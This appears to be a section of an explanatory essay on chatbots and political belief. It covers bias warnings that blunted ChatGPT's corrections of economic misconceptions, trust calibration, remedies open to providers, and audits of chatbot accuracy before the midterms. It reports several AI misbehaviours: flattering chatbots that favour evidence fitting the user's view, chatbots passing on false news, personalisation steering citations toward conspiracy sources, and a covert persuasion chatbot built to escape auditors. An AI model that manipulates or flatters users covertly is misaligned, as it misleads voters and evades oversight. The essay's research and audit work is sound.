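An experiment with a truthful chatbot gives more reason for concern. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked Americans about six claims that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that every job an immigrant takes means one less for a citizen. In the initial survey, 93% believed at least one. In the main experiment, 2,144 people discussed such a belief with ChatGPT, which was told to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

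Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read nothing. Another read a general caution that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party, so Republicans read about a liberal skew and Democrats about a conservative one. The fourth also read about political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photo of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever they were likely to dislike.

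| DiGiuseppe and Robison: what people read first | Fall in belief in the misconception (points on a scale from 0 to 4) | Compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | – |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% smaller |
| The same, with Altman's donations and the photo | 0.86 | 28% smaller |

Without a warning, 34% of people gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. The warnings kept some people from accepting a correction that most economists would endorse. Some of the six beliefs, such as the comparison of a government's budget with a household's, are more open to dispute than others, but the strongest warning had a clear average effect across all six.

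People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, as if defending their side. They were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. The warnings had similar effects on Democrats and Republicans, so a politician of either party could probably make supporters harder to correct by calling a chatbot biased.

The general caution had no detectable effect, but Orchinik and Rand's warning, which was also general, had a large one. This may be because the caution presented bias as an accident that developers try to fix, while Orchinik and Rand told people that someone might have set up the chatbot to manipulate them. That is only a guess, since the experiments also differed in their topics and chatbots. Labels that only identify the author also seem weak. PsyPost reports that marking political messages as AI-generated didn't stop people from believing them.

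It is reasonable to discount a source after learning that it may be biased. But neither warning included information about how often the chatbot is wrong, or about what. Users need some idea of these error rates to know how much to discount its claims, as they do with a flattering chatbot.

People can learn such rates from experience. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged an AI's answers over 50 trials, and for one group the AI expressed too much confidence. At first, this group accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. This gain in calibration depends on finding out whether the AI was right, which a voter who asks a chatbot about a tax may never do.

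### What providers can change

Instructing a chatbot to be accurate has some of the best evidence from experiments on people of any remedy available to the companies that run chatbots. In Costello and colleagues' work on conspiracy theories, the instruction reduced the chatbot's ability to spread a theory much more than its ability to debunk one. Corrective conversations also worked, once people knew that the chatbot might have misled them.

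A provider could also have another AI system check each claim before the user sees it, as researchers already do after a conversation. None of the experiments described here tested how such checks would affect people's beliefs. Checking claims one by one would also miss misleading omissions.

The case for reducing flattery is less direct. Researchers have measured the effects of making chatbots more agreeable or more disagreeable, which differs from making an ordinary chatbot a little less flattering. Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots made political views slightly less extreme, but less extreme views aren't necessarily more accurate. In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the chatbot's choice of examples seemed to matter more than its praise, so removing compliments may achieve little if the chatbot still offers mostly evidence that fits the user's view.

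### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't see a company's hidden instructions to its chatbot, but they can audit the chatbot by asking it questions and recording the answers. Several organisations did this before the 2026 midterms. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The States United Democracy Center (2026) examined nearly 1,000 answers about elections and found that chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

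These figures describe chatbots at one moment, and two audits with different questions are hard to compare. Repeating the same questions shows whether a chatbot has changed. Researchers put more than 12,000 fixed questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). Kulp (2025) reports that they collected over 16 million answers and found that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time. An audit like this could detect a sudden change, such as Grok's claims about South Africa, within a day or so if its questions covered the right subjects.

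NewsGuard repeatedly tests whether chatbots pass on false claims in the news. Chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The rate might have risen because chatbots became less accurate or because they started answering questions they used to decline.

Audits also have to allow for personalisation, because an auditor with a new account would not see its effects. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the midterms 3,000 times, giving them the same search results each time but varying the notes they had about the user. If a note said the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media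 raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points.

The covert chatbot in Velez and colleagues' field experiment would have been even harder to detect. Because it argued against each person's own view, its answers could have looked balanced on average. An auditor would have to pose as users with opposite views and keep up ordinary conversations until the subject arose to detect the persuasion. Velez and colleagues argue that open persuasion is easier to regulate than covert persuasion and more likely to put users off.

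All of these audits test chatbots, not people. Their results could improve users' calibration by showing how often a chatbot is wrong about a particular subject, which warnings leave out. To test that, researchers could show a chatbot's error rate on election questions to a random half of its users, then see whether they believe fewer of its false claims than the other half and just as many of its true ones.
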